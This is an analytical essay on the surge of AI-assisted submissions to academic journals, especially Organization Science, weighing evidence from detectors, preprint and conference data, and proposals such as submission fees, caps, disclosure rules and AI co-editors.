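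Kusumegi and colleagues also identified AI users in one period and measured their output in others. Authors with a flagged abstract in 2023 posted 17% more papers a month in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25% more under the stricter threshold. The same comparison before ChatGPT found no increase. But the comparison has no control group, so anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 would count as an effect of AI. A comparison with a control group that included future AI users gave an increase of 7%, which they consider a lower bound.

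Based on the reply, AI users probably do produce more papers, but an increase of 7% to 25% is more credible than the original 36% to 60%. Even the smaller figures don't show that AI caused the increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, because people may start using a chatbot when they are about to write more anyway.

The flaw also casts doubt on the reported differences between groups of authors. The original study found the largest gains among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, up to 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. Chatbots could well help most with writing in a second language, but the false increase is larger for any group whose abstracts the detector flags more often, whether because its members use AI more or because their own style resembles a chatbot's. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation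 may bias perceptions*, found that using one benchmark for all countries and fields can make existing differences in style look like AI use.

Gains of this size seem too small to explain the 42% rise in submissions at Organization Science on their own. If 60% of the journal's authors had used AI throughout 2024 and 2025, which is probably too high, each would have had to submit 70% more papers to raise the total by 42%. Either AI had a much larger effect by 2025 than in early 2024, or it brought in new authors, or something else contributed. A larger effect is plausible because the preprint data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and AI research tools that can search the literature became available. The preprint estimates may also miss newcomers, since the replication by Renault and colleagues covers only authors with at least four earlier papers.

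The smaller estimates fit the journal's flat submissions in 2023. If a fifth of authors used AI that year and each wrote 17% more, the total would have risen by only about 3%.

Anyone who repeated the analysis with Organization Science's own records would run into the same problem if they compared authors before and after their first high-scoring abstract. The editors could avoid it by, for example, identifying AI users in 2023 and counting their submissions in 2025.

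### Are papers with AI writing weaker elsewhere?

The flaw doesn't affect the Science study's finding on quality, which doesn't depend on when authors adopted AI. The researchers measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch formula, reversed so that higher scores meant harder text. They measured quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Human-written preprints were more likely to be published if their text was harder, while AI-assisted preprints were less likely to be. The researchers found the same reversal for long words and promotional language.

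Publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality, because a good paper in the social sciences can take years to appear. But the pattern was similar when the researchers used reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, an AI conference, so publication delays probably don't explain the result.

This is the best outside support for the editors' view that dense AI prose often accompanies weak research. But the flagged abstracts that are hardest to read may be those with the most AI writing, so the reversal could reflect the amount of AI writing rather than the complexity of the prose. It could also reflect differences between authors, because the researchers controlled only for field and month of posting. At Organization Science, such differences seem to account for most of the gap in desk rejections.

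AI use was also associated with citing a wider range of work. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average. Citing more widely doesn't make a paper good, but it is some evidence that AI users don't simply recycle the best-known literature.

### Submissions to other journals

*The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, the system that handles Organization Science's submissions, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. Dahl's figure of 17% growth for 2025 therefore probably refers to the first quarter. Organization Science's estimated growth of about a third in 2025 was about twice Dahl's figure but nearly five times the full-year average.

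Other journals may now be catching up. In the first quarter of 2026, ScholarOne submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier. Dahl reports that submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 in a quarter of 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl suggests that people submitting low-effort AI papers may be targeting the journals least able to screen them, but says the data can't establish this. Some of the difference probably comes from how the groups were chosen. Journals with very few submissions in one quarter include some for which that quarter was unusually slow, and their submissions would tend to recover the next year even without AI.

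Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on the platform rose by 72% and total decisions by 43%. Editors desk-rejected 1.69 manuscripts per acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances rose by about 17%. Dahl treats desk rejections as a reasonable proxy for quality, but a journal with limited space has to reject a larger share of submissions when it receives more of them, even if their quality hasn't changed.

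Some journals have grown much faster than Organization Science. *Learning, Media and Technology*, an education journal, received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and about 1,300 in 2025, and its editors expected more than 2,000 in 2026. *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* (Belshaw, 2026) reports these numbers from the journal's own editorial. Submissions to *Information Polity*, a journal about government and technology, have more than doubled since 2023, its editors write in *An Explosion of Submissions* (Meijer and Webster, 2026). They first took the increase as a sign that the journal was becoming more attractive, much as the editors of Organization Science did in 2024.

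Such editorials are a biased sample, because editors whose submissions haven't risen have little reason to write one. The totals also don't separate manuscripts by AI use, so they reflect the editors' workload but not how much of it is due to chatbots. Some of the five-year growth at *Learning, Media and Technology* may have come before ChatGPT.

### Why economics looks different

Economics is close to management in its methods and career incentives, but AI writing has grown more modestly there. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, who has collected the most useful data, reports in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) that AI writing appeared in 25% to 50% of working papers by the summer of 2026, but he describes the pattern in submissions as "a less dramatic story".

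In an earlier analysis, from June 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham compared growth in new papers before and after 2024. This is a better test than checking whether the number of new papers rose, because it was rising long before chatbots. The table's last column, calculated from the growth rates, shows how many more papers there were after two years than there would have been at the earlier rate.

| Papers | Yearly growth, 2022–24 | Yearly growth, 2024–26 | Extra papers after two years |
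|---|---|---|---|
| Economics on arXiv | 14% | 19% | 9% |
| Statistics on arXiv | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Machine learning on arXiv | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) | 5% | 9% | 8% |

These increases are far smaller than the one at Organization Science, whose submissions had been growing by only 3% to 5% a year before ChatGPT. The comparison could understate AI's effect, since ChatGPT was already available for more than a year of the 2022–24 period. The NBER figures also cover only its affiliated researchers, because no one else can post there.

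SSRN may be a bigger exception than it appears. Goldsmith-Pinkham estimates that annual growth in its total stock of economics and finance papers recently rose from about 5% to about 10%. Because the stock includes every paper ever posted, this would mean that the number of new papers per year at least doubled. The estimate relies on a handful of archived web pages, and Goldsmith-Pinkham calls it the softest evidence in the analysis. Still, SSRN is the main server for economics and finance working papers, so a real increase there would matter more than the one on arXiv.

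Submissions to the American Economic Association's journals have risen recently, but its flagship, the American Economic Review, still received fewer in 2025 than at its peak in 2018. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that higher submission fees may have contributed to the earlier decline. The fee for nonmembers rose from $200 in 2015 to $300 by 2020. Two of the association's other journals, on applied economics and economic policy, have grown substantially.

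Economists may be using chatbots mostly on papers they would have written anyway, which the Organization Science data also don't rule out. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that they may take more time off or test more ideas before choosing one, and that having to present and defend research in public may discourage people from submitting work they barely understand.

Economics may also be behind other fields. By September, Goldsmith-Pinkham was reporting substantial growth in working papers. Economists write these before submitting them to journals, so submissions could grow in 2027.

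### Conferences that were already growing

Submission counts at a single venue can be misleading. ICLR received 7,243 submissions for its 2024 meeting and about 20,000 for 2026, an increase of roughly 66% a year. Over about the same period, the number of new machine-learning papers on arXiv grew by 18% a year, no faster than before.

Submissions to a field's best-known conference can therefore grow faster than the number of papers in the field. Authors may have switched from other conferences, resubmitted rejected papers or sent in work they never posted publicly. The same could happen at a prestigious management journal. Goldsmith-Pinkham notes that AI conferences were growing rapidly before AI coding agents arrived, and that the field has gained new research questions as well as new tools. A comparison of ICLR submissions before and after ChatGPT would attribute the effects of all these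 factors to chatbots.

Growth seems to have accelerated sharply for the 2027 meeting. Goldsmith-Pinkham quotes a September 2026 post in which the AI researcher Denny Zhou said the meeting had received more submissions than all previous ICLR meetings combined. If so, it received more than 27,000, the combined total for the 2024 and 2026 meetings alone. An increase that large would be hard to explain without AI, even at a conference that was already growing fast.

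A small investigation suggests that some people who submit these papers don't understand them. Interviewers approached ten author groups whose submissions ICLR had desk-rejected, and only one group answered every question about its own paper. The others struggled or never completed an interview. As Goldsmith-Pinkham cautions, this is a selected sample, so it doesn't show how common such papers are. But the interviews tested whether authors understood their papers, which neither a detector nor a readability formula can measure, and a journal could do the same with a random sample of its submissions.

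### Dissertations and published articles

Measuring the share of texts with AI writing avoids some of these problems. Dissertations are especially useful because each doctoral student normally submits just one, so a rise in the share with AI writing can't be due to students producing more of them.

Gross and colleagues found the 29% rate in US science and engineering dissertations from the first five months of 2026. AI writing was more common at lower-ranked programs and, as at Organization Science, among writers from non-English-speaking countries. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI, so most students whose abstracts contained AI writing didn't acknowledge it.

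Gross and colleagues also looked at graduates' careers, though they did not measure the quality of the dissertations. Among graduates of the same program in the same year, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. The researchers treat careers as a possible sign of how well students were trained. But students who already planned to leave academia had less reason to spend months perfecting a dissertation, and might have used a chatbot because of that. The career result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI made anyone a worse scientist.

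AI writing is rarer in published articles. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* ran Pangram on the full text of articles from 13 major biomedical journals and found almost no AI writing in those from 2021 to 2024. Julian Nyarko found it in 3.3% of articles in top law reviews in 2025 and 15.2% in 2026, according to Leiter Reports (2026), but only 1.1% of all the words in the 2026 articles appeared to be AI-written. The figure for Organization Science below comes from the World Bank's *Weekly links July 31*, which describes the editors' chart of submissions.

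| Texts | Period | Share with AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to Organization Science | Early 2026 | Over 60% |
| Economics working papers | Summer 2026 | 25–50% |
| US science and engineering dissertations | January–May 2026 | 29% |
| Articles in top law reviews | 2026 | 15.2% |
| Articles in 13 biomedical journals | 2025 | 12.4% |

These figures define AI writing differently, so the exact gaps between them don't mean much. Organization Science counts any abstract that scores above 15%, while the law and biomedical figures count articles in which Pangram flagged at least some of the text. Published articles also reflect what authors wrote a year or more earlier and what editors chose to accept. Even so, the rates rose steeply in every group with earlier figures for comparison, as they did at Organization Science, though AI writing appears to have spread unusually far there.

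Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion in a much larger study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analyzed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They found that most trends in vocabulary, topics, structure and collaboration continued after 2022 as before. The variety of words within a paper showed no significant break in any field, and the use of scientific terms kept rising.

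Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 common words. After 2022, 796 of them became significantly more frequent, including "underscore", and 199 became less frequent, including "good" and "happen". Another 71, including "delve", rose and then fell. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. The affected words make up about 7% of the common words tested, which is a substantial change in three years. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible because their papers contain tens of millions of different words, but many of those must be names, symbols and rare technical terms.

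This study and the one at Organization Science measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Bekkerman and colleagues did not calculate Flesch scores, and a paper can have a varied vocabulary and still be hard to read. They included no management research, and the only rejected manuscripts they included were those that had also been posted on arXiv. They also averaged over all papers in a field, so a change in a minority of papers would be hard to see. Their results are a good reason to doubt that AI has changed science as a whole, but they can't show whether journals are receiving more weak manuscripts.

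### Are weak papers becoming harder to recognize?

The data from Organization Science end in February 2026, and later reports suggest that weak papers have become more polished. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in November that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen", so that they sound better even though the argument isn't quite there (Marketplace, *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026). In December the computational biologist Stephen Turner wrote in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026) that producing an article that at least looks serious now costs almost nothing.

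Munger, by contrast, easily spotted three AI-written manuscripts. But a chatbot's style is easier to recognize than a flawed argument, and an editor who catches three such manuscripts can't know how many others went unnoticed.

These are impressions from a few people, and no study has yet measured whether editors have become worse at spotting weak papers. If they have, the gap in desk rejections that Organization Science found could shrink even if the research doesn't improve. It could also shrink because newer models help authors produce better papers. Rejection rates alone wouldn't show which had happened, since editors would send more AI-heavy manuscripts to reviewers in both cases.

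The rejection rate could also become less informative because overloaded editors reject papers without judging them. A journal returned Turner's own manuscript unreviewed, explaining in a letter that submissions had risen dramatically and it didn't have enough reviewing capacity. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv recently capped individual submissions, also because of overload.

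The Science study predicted that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose would rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. This could widen the gap in desk rejections between non-native English teams and other teams at Organization Science. It would also make the rejection rate a worse measure of quality, especially for newcomers.

A journal could check whether its editors still catch weak papers by having specialists examine a random sample of manuscripts in depth, including the data and code, without knowing the AI scores or the editors' decisions. If the specialists found more serious errors in the AI-heavy manuscripts but editors rejected those manuscripts no more often than others, the screening would be failing. If the specialists found no more errors in the AI-heavy manuscripts than in others, the research itself would probably have improved.

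## What journals and universities have done or proposed

Organization Science has coped with the rise in submissions mainly by recruiting more volunteers. Gartenberg and colleagues report that the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the average load steady for deputy editors and reviewers and lowered it for senior editors. Before ChatGPT, six deputy editors shared about 1,100 submissions a year, or roughly 185 each. In 2025, eleven shared about 1,800, or roughly 165 each, though some handle more than 250.

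AI writing is only part of the reason for the expansion. The team that took over in 2023 also needed more editors to clear an inherited backlog and make decisions faster. Since ChatGPT's release, the journal has received an average of 30 manuscripts a month that score above 30%, and perhaps twice that by 2025. Each deputy editor therefore handles between three and six of them a month, which is a nuisance but not a large burden. The editors are more worried about continued growth, since they can't keep doubling the number of volunteers.

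Conferences have expanded even faster. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people. But a conference can ask its own authors to review, and AAAI had 75,000 of them. Far fewer people can serve as a journal's deputy editors, who must be able to judge any paper in a subfield.

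### The journal's own rules

Organization Science already had guidance on AI before the study. The archive of its newsletter, *So Here's the Idea*, lists a June 2025 post announcing new guidance. In June 2026, two months after the study came out, the journal's submission steps for authors still included no separate question about AI, no submission fee and no limit on the number of manuscripts.

Authors must certify that they follow the publisher's ethics policies. According to INFORMS's *Language Editing & Writing Support*, authors must verify any AI-generated content, and a manuscript with invented references may face immediate rejection. AI systems can't be authors. These rules cover things an editor can check, but they don't address manuscripts with real references and an empty argument, the kind the editors complain about most. Management Science, another INFORMS journal, tells authors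 that it "cannot prevent" them from using generative AI.

Pierce told WashU that one reason to be cautious about new rules is that AI changes so quickly that static policies soon become outdated. He has also come to think that journals should design a new review process from scratch rather than adjust the current one.

*Organization Science* is trying a different submission format in a special issue, "AI-Enabled Frontiers in Organizational Science", which opened for submissions on October 1, 2026, according to the journal's *Calls for Papers*. Its "Call for Science" asks for short proposals and working prototypes. An editor can read a short proposal faster than a 50-page manuscript, and can try out a prototype. The issue also follows the editors' advice that journals should openly ask for ambitious work, even if it is messier than usual. In the study, the editors hoped that AI would help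 researchers apply better methods to old questions and find new questions in the gaps between fields. But chatbots can also write proposals and code prototypes, so the format may not keep out weak work. Murray (2026) discussed AI in qualitative research in a separate October editorial, *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI*.

### Detector scores as a flag

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that editors could see each manuscript's AI score and look more closely at high-scoring manuscripts before sending them to reviewers. They oppose automatic rejection, which they call premature and likely to lead authors to game the score.

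The study's own counts show what automatic rejection would have done to the manuscripts that arrived after ChatGPT's release:

| Reject all abstracts scoring | Submissions removed | Manuscripts kept from reviewers | Invitations to revise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 473 (10%) | 144 (6%) | 15 (3%) |
| 30% or more | 1,190 (25%) | 454 (18%) | 55 (11%) |

A cutoff at 70% would have saved reviewers very little work, because editors already stop most of these manuscripts. A cutoff at 30% would have saved more, but it would also have excluded one in nine of the papers that editors wanted to see again. The true losses would be somewhat larger, since 94 manuscripts above 30% had no decision yet. Authors would also adapt, because anyone can rewrite a 250-word abstract until the score drops.

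A flag avoids these losses if editors treat it as a reason to read carefully, but they may come to treat it as a reason to reject. It would also make rejection rates less informative. The rates in the study are useful evidence partly because editors decided without seeing the scores. If editors saw the scores first, a high rejection rate for AI-heavy manuscripts could simply reflect the flag. The journal could reduce both problems by showing the score only after an editor has recorded a first judgment.

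Thiel fears that detection and fees will reproduce the "cultural bottleneck" that has always determined what counts as publishable, and cites research showing that detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers. That research tested older detectors, and Pangram does much better. But even a perfect detector would bring more scrutiny to teams outside English-speaking countries, because those teams use AI more. Their manuscripts are already desk-rejected at a much higher rate.

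In its newsletter essay, Organization Science proposes that the field compare detectors and decide what balance of false positives and false negatives it can accept. That balance should depend on how the scores are used. A false positive takes only a few minutes of an editor's time if the score just prompts a closer look, but it denies an author a fair hearing if a high score automatically blocks the submission.

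### Disclosure

Many journals ask authors to say how they used AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham checked the policies of 50 leading economics journals and found that 34 were covered only by their publisher's policy. Another 12 had their own guidance, and he found no public requirement for the other four. Authors can easily miss a publisher's rule. For example, Wiley requires disclosure from everyone who submits to its journals, but Econometrica, which it publishes, doesn't mention this when authors submit.

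The rules also differ in what they cover. The American Economic Association asks authors to disclose AI used for drafting or editing, while the Journal of Labor Economics asks only about writing and substantial rewriting. The medical journal JAMA asks for the tool's name, version number and manufacturer, the dates of use, and the parts of the manuscript involved. Goldsmith-Pinkham asks what decision a disclosure is meant to inform. A version number might help a reader reproduce an analysis, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a chatbot's grammar corrections matter.

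*Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing*, from the management journal Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes (OBHDP), requires authors to fill in a disclosure form when they submit. Only the editors see the form during review, and the journal publishes it with the article if the paper is accepted. For most uses of AI, such as editing prose or debugging code, the form is enough. If AI was part of the method, for example by coding interviews, authors must also describe it in the manuscript so that reviewers can judge whether the method is valid. The Academy of Management (AOM) also requires authors to notify it when they use AI.

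Hiding the disclosure form from reviewers protects honest authors from reviewers who dislike AI, but not from editors who do. This protection matters because disclosing carries a risk that authors could avoid by staying silent. If journals don't check, the rule mostly burdens authors who follow it.

So far, compliance and enforcement look poor. Munger complained about undisclosed AI use in three manuscripts, but no action followed. Three cases can't show how often this happens, and an editor who can't prove AI use may have good reason not to act. But most of the recent US science and engineering dissertations with AI writing also lacked a disclosure.

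A journal could measure compliance without accusing anyone by comparing disclosure forms with detector scores for all its submissions. If most high-scoring manuscripts had no disclosure, the forms would be a poor guide to how authors use AI.

Gartenberg and colleagues object that disclosure does nothing about the volume of submissions, since editors still have to read manuscripts that disclose AI use. They also reject bans on AI as unrealistic and harmful to research. An anonymous reader quoted in the newsletter called generic disclosure boxes "theater" and asked for detailed examples of AI used well.

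### Submission fees

An author who sends a journal ten weak manuscripts pays nothing for the hours editors spend on them. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of a fee that increases with the number of manuscripts an author has under review at once. The first might be free, the second $200 and the third $500. Authors who submit at a normal rate would pay little or nothing.

The editors offer fees as an idea for discussion and don't recommend them outright. They worry that fees would burden scholars with little money and penalize people who produce a lot of good work. Thiel objects that fees protect a system that already excludes many scholars.

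A more practical problem is that few authors at Organization Science would ever pay an escalating fee. Almost two-thirds of the manuscripts in the study's desk-rejection regressions came from people who were first author of only one submission in about five years. Some of them were probably coauthors on other manuscripts, but most of the journal's volume doesn't seem to come from people who submit many papers. An author who writes ten papers a year can also avoid the fee by sending each to a different journal. The fee would work better if a publisher or a group of journals counted submissions together.

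A flat fee would apply to everyone, but it would have to be high to change behavior. If a top-tier article is worth $116,000 to a business school professor, as Lowry and colleagues estimate, a 1% chance of acceptance is worth $1,160. A $300 fee would deter only submissions with less than about a 0.3% chance, ignoring the author's time. Many schools would also pay the fee from a research budget, while a scholar without one might give up on a paper with a much better chance.

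The best evidence so far is the decline in submissions to the American Economic Review, which may be partly due to its higher fees. But many other things changed over those years, and the fee didn't rise with the number of submissions.

### Caps on submissions

Organization Science also mentions yearly caps on submissions per author in its newsletter essay. A cap treats rich and poor authors alike, but it blocks papers over the limit regardless of their quality. Two prominent venues introduced caps in 2026.

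The preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

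The 4.4% increase shows that the cap didn't immediately reverse the growth, though it may still have had an effect. Doubling in two years means average growth of about 3% a month, so October was close to the trend, but monthly totals fluctuate and nobody knows what October's would have been without a cap. Most researchers post far fewer than two papers a month, so the limit can directly affect only a small group, and they can also ask a coauthor to submit.

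Total submissions are a poor measure of success, because a cap aimed at people who post many thin papers could succeed even while submissions from everyone else kept growing. More useful measures would be how many papers came from people who had previously exceeded the limit, how many of those papers now arrive under a coauthor's name, and whether moderators are rejecting fewer thin papers.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted stricter experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Each submission is public, carries the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

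The rules make it riskier and harder to submit a bad paper. Anyone can see from STOC's list who sent in a careless paper, whereas under anonymous review only the editors know. An author also has to understand a proof well enough to explain it on camera, although a chatbot can write the script. However, reviewers who know the authors' names may favor famous authors, and adopting the same rules at Organization Science would end its double-blind review.

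The two previous editions of STOC had drawn about 800 submissions each, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. The rules didn't keep submissions at their earlier level, though they may have prevented a larger increase. The count also doesn't measure quality, and some of the additional papers may be good because AI has become much better at proving theorems. The committee will be better able to judge the rules after the reviews, when it can see how many papers contained serious errors and whether the videos helped to identify them.

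### An AI co-editor and submission by invitation

Thiel wants journals to use more AI. Each journal would train an AI co-editor on its published articles and its editors' strategy. Authors would get limited time to discuss their submission with it, and it would explain precisely where a manuscript fell short. Reviewers could also consult it about literature and theory, leaving them more time for the methods and the integrity of the data.

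The co-editor's main purpose would be to separate an author's ideas from their style. Thiel imagines it telling an editor that a paper's contribution is new and its evidence sound, but that its argument follows an order the journal's readers won't expect. A tired editor might reject such a paper as badly written.

Training the system on published articles could defeat this purpose. Those articles are the 8% that got through the current process, so an AI trained on them might pick up the same preference for familiar prose. The training data would include no good papers that editors had wrongly rejected. Another difficulty, which Thiel acknowledges, is that complex ideas in unfamiliar prose can look like vague ideas in wordy AI prose. Authors could also have a chatbot revise a paper until the co-editor rated it favorably, which worked on the AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested.

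Evidence on whether AI can review papers well is growing but mixed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They chose human reviews that editors and authors considered unusually good, which makes the comparison harder for the AI. They also cite two studies of journal manuscripts with conflicting results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

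None of these comparisons tests Thiel's central claim, that an AI can recognize a good idea in unfamiliar prose. A journal could test it by having the AI co-editor assess old manuscripts, including rejected ones that later became influential elsewhere. It could also have human translators or editors rewrite the same papers in several scholarly styles and check whether the AI co-editor's assessments stayed the same.

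The Organization Science editors support a more limited role for AI. They point to tools such as refine.ink, which authors use to find problems before submitting, and suggest that similar tools might one day check a paper's technical and design issues for reviewers. Confidentiality and intellectual property remain obstacles. Verma warns that machine evaluation could harm science, but notes that it is tempting because unpaid early-career researchers, many already overburdened, do much of the reviewing.

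Thiel's other proposal is submission by invitation. Authors would register a planned paper, or discuss it with the AI co-editor, and human editors would then decide whether to invite the full manuscript. Thiel hopes reviewers would be less hostile to papers the journal had invited. Management and Organization Review already uses a form of editorial pre-approval.

Inviting papers based on proposals would save editors time only if proposals are much quicker to judge than papers. The format could also attract many more submissions, since a chatbot can write twenty proposals in an afternoon. The special issue at Organization Science uses short proposals. If the journal published how many it received, how long editors spent on each and how the resulting papers fared in review, other journals could judge whether to copy the format.

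### Judging a few best works

Gartenberg and colleagues argue that journals can treat only the symptoms as long as universities reward researchers for publishing more papers. At a minimum, they want schools to disclose publication bonuses and rewards tied to journal lists. Disclosure would take little effort, and it would let researchers replace the study's rough proxy for incentives with data on actual incentives.

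More broadly, the editors propose that promotion committees read candidates' papers and reward exceptional quality. Pierce told WashU that universities should focus on "the best few contributions of scholars". The editors also want hiring to change, because schools increasingly expect doctoral students to have top publications before their first job. This leaves students less time for the paper they write alone, which is the best evidence of what they can do by themselves. Gianfranco Bertone, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, similarly argues in the university's *AI can help scientists publish less* (2026) that the best result of AI for science in general would be fewer and better papers.

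Judging candidates on a few works weakens the incentive to produce many, but doesn't remove it. Suppose the quality of each paper is a random number between 0 and 100, and a committee looks at a candidate's best three. On average, the best three score 67 out of five papers, 82 out of ten and 90 out of twenty. Writing twenty papers instead of ten doubles the candidate's paper count but raises the average of the best three by only about a tenth. If writing more papers makes each one worse, a candidate could easily be better off with ten.

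This works only if the committee reads the papers. If it judges them by the journals they appeared in, a candidate still needs three acceptances from top journals and has a strong reason to submit often. Organization Science could then receive as many manuscripts as before.

Committees would also have to guard against the bias and legal challenges that make some schools prefer counts. They could have several outside experts rate the chosen works separately before seeing the rest of the candidate's record.

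The editors don't name a business school that has made the change. The closest example is in theoretical computer science, where Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test how well candidates understand those works. The effect of this recommendation depends on how many departments follow it. A single department can do little to help journals, because its candidates also need to satisfy hiring committees elsewhere that still count publications.

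### Three scenarios for peer review

Gartenberg and colleagues point out that universal peer review is fairly recent. Nature began requiring outside review of every submitted article only in 1973, and The Lancet followed in 1976. The system relies on volunteers who believe their judgments shape what counts as good science. The editors describe three ways peer review might develop.

In the first scenario, the current trouble is temporary. Detection improves, editors keep rejecting weak AI-written manuscripts, and authors learn that submitting them is a waste of time. This would require rejection to discourage even authors who write fast enough to make up for it, and editors to keep recognizing weak papers as the prose improves. The editors expect the problem to last if schools keep rewarding publication counts.

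In the second scenario, submissions keep rising until the best editors and reviewers quit. AI reviewers then assess AI-written papers, and a publication no longer shows that any expert found the work worthwhile. Gartenberg and colleagues think this may be the most likely path if journals and universities do nothing. Organization Science hasn't reached that point because it has found enough editors to keep workloads steady. An early warning would be a rise in the number of people a journal has to ask before it finds three willing reviewers. Most journals could track this from their own records.

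The third scenario requires universities and journals to change what they reward. Researchers would then use AI to attempt work that had been out of reach, and a project that once took 15 years might take one year. The editors call this the hardest path. Reviewers would probably also have more work on each paper, because such a project would give them far more data, code and analysis to check.
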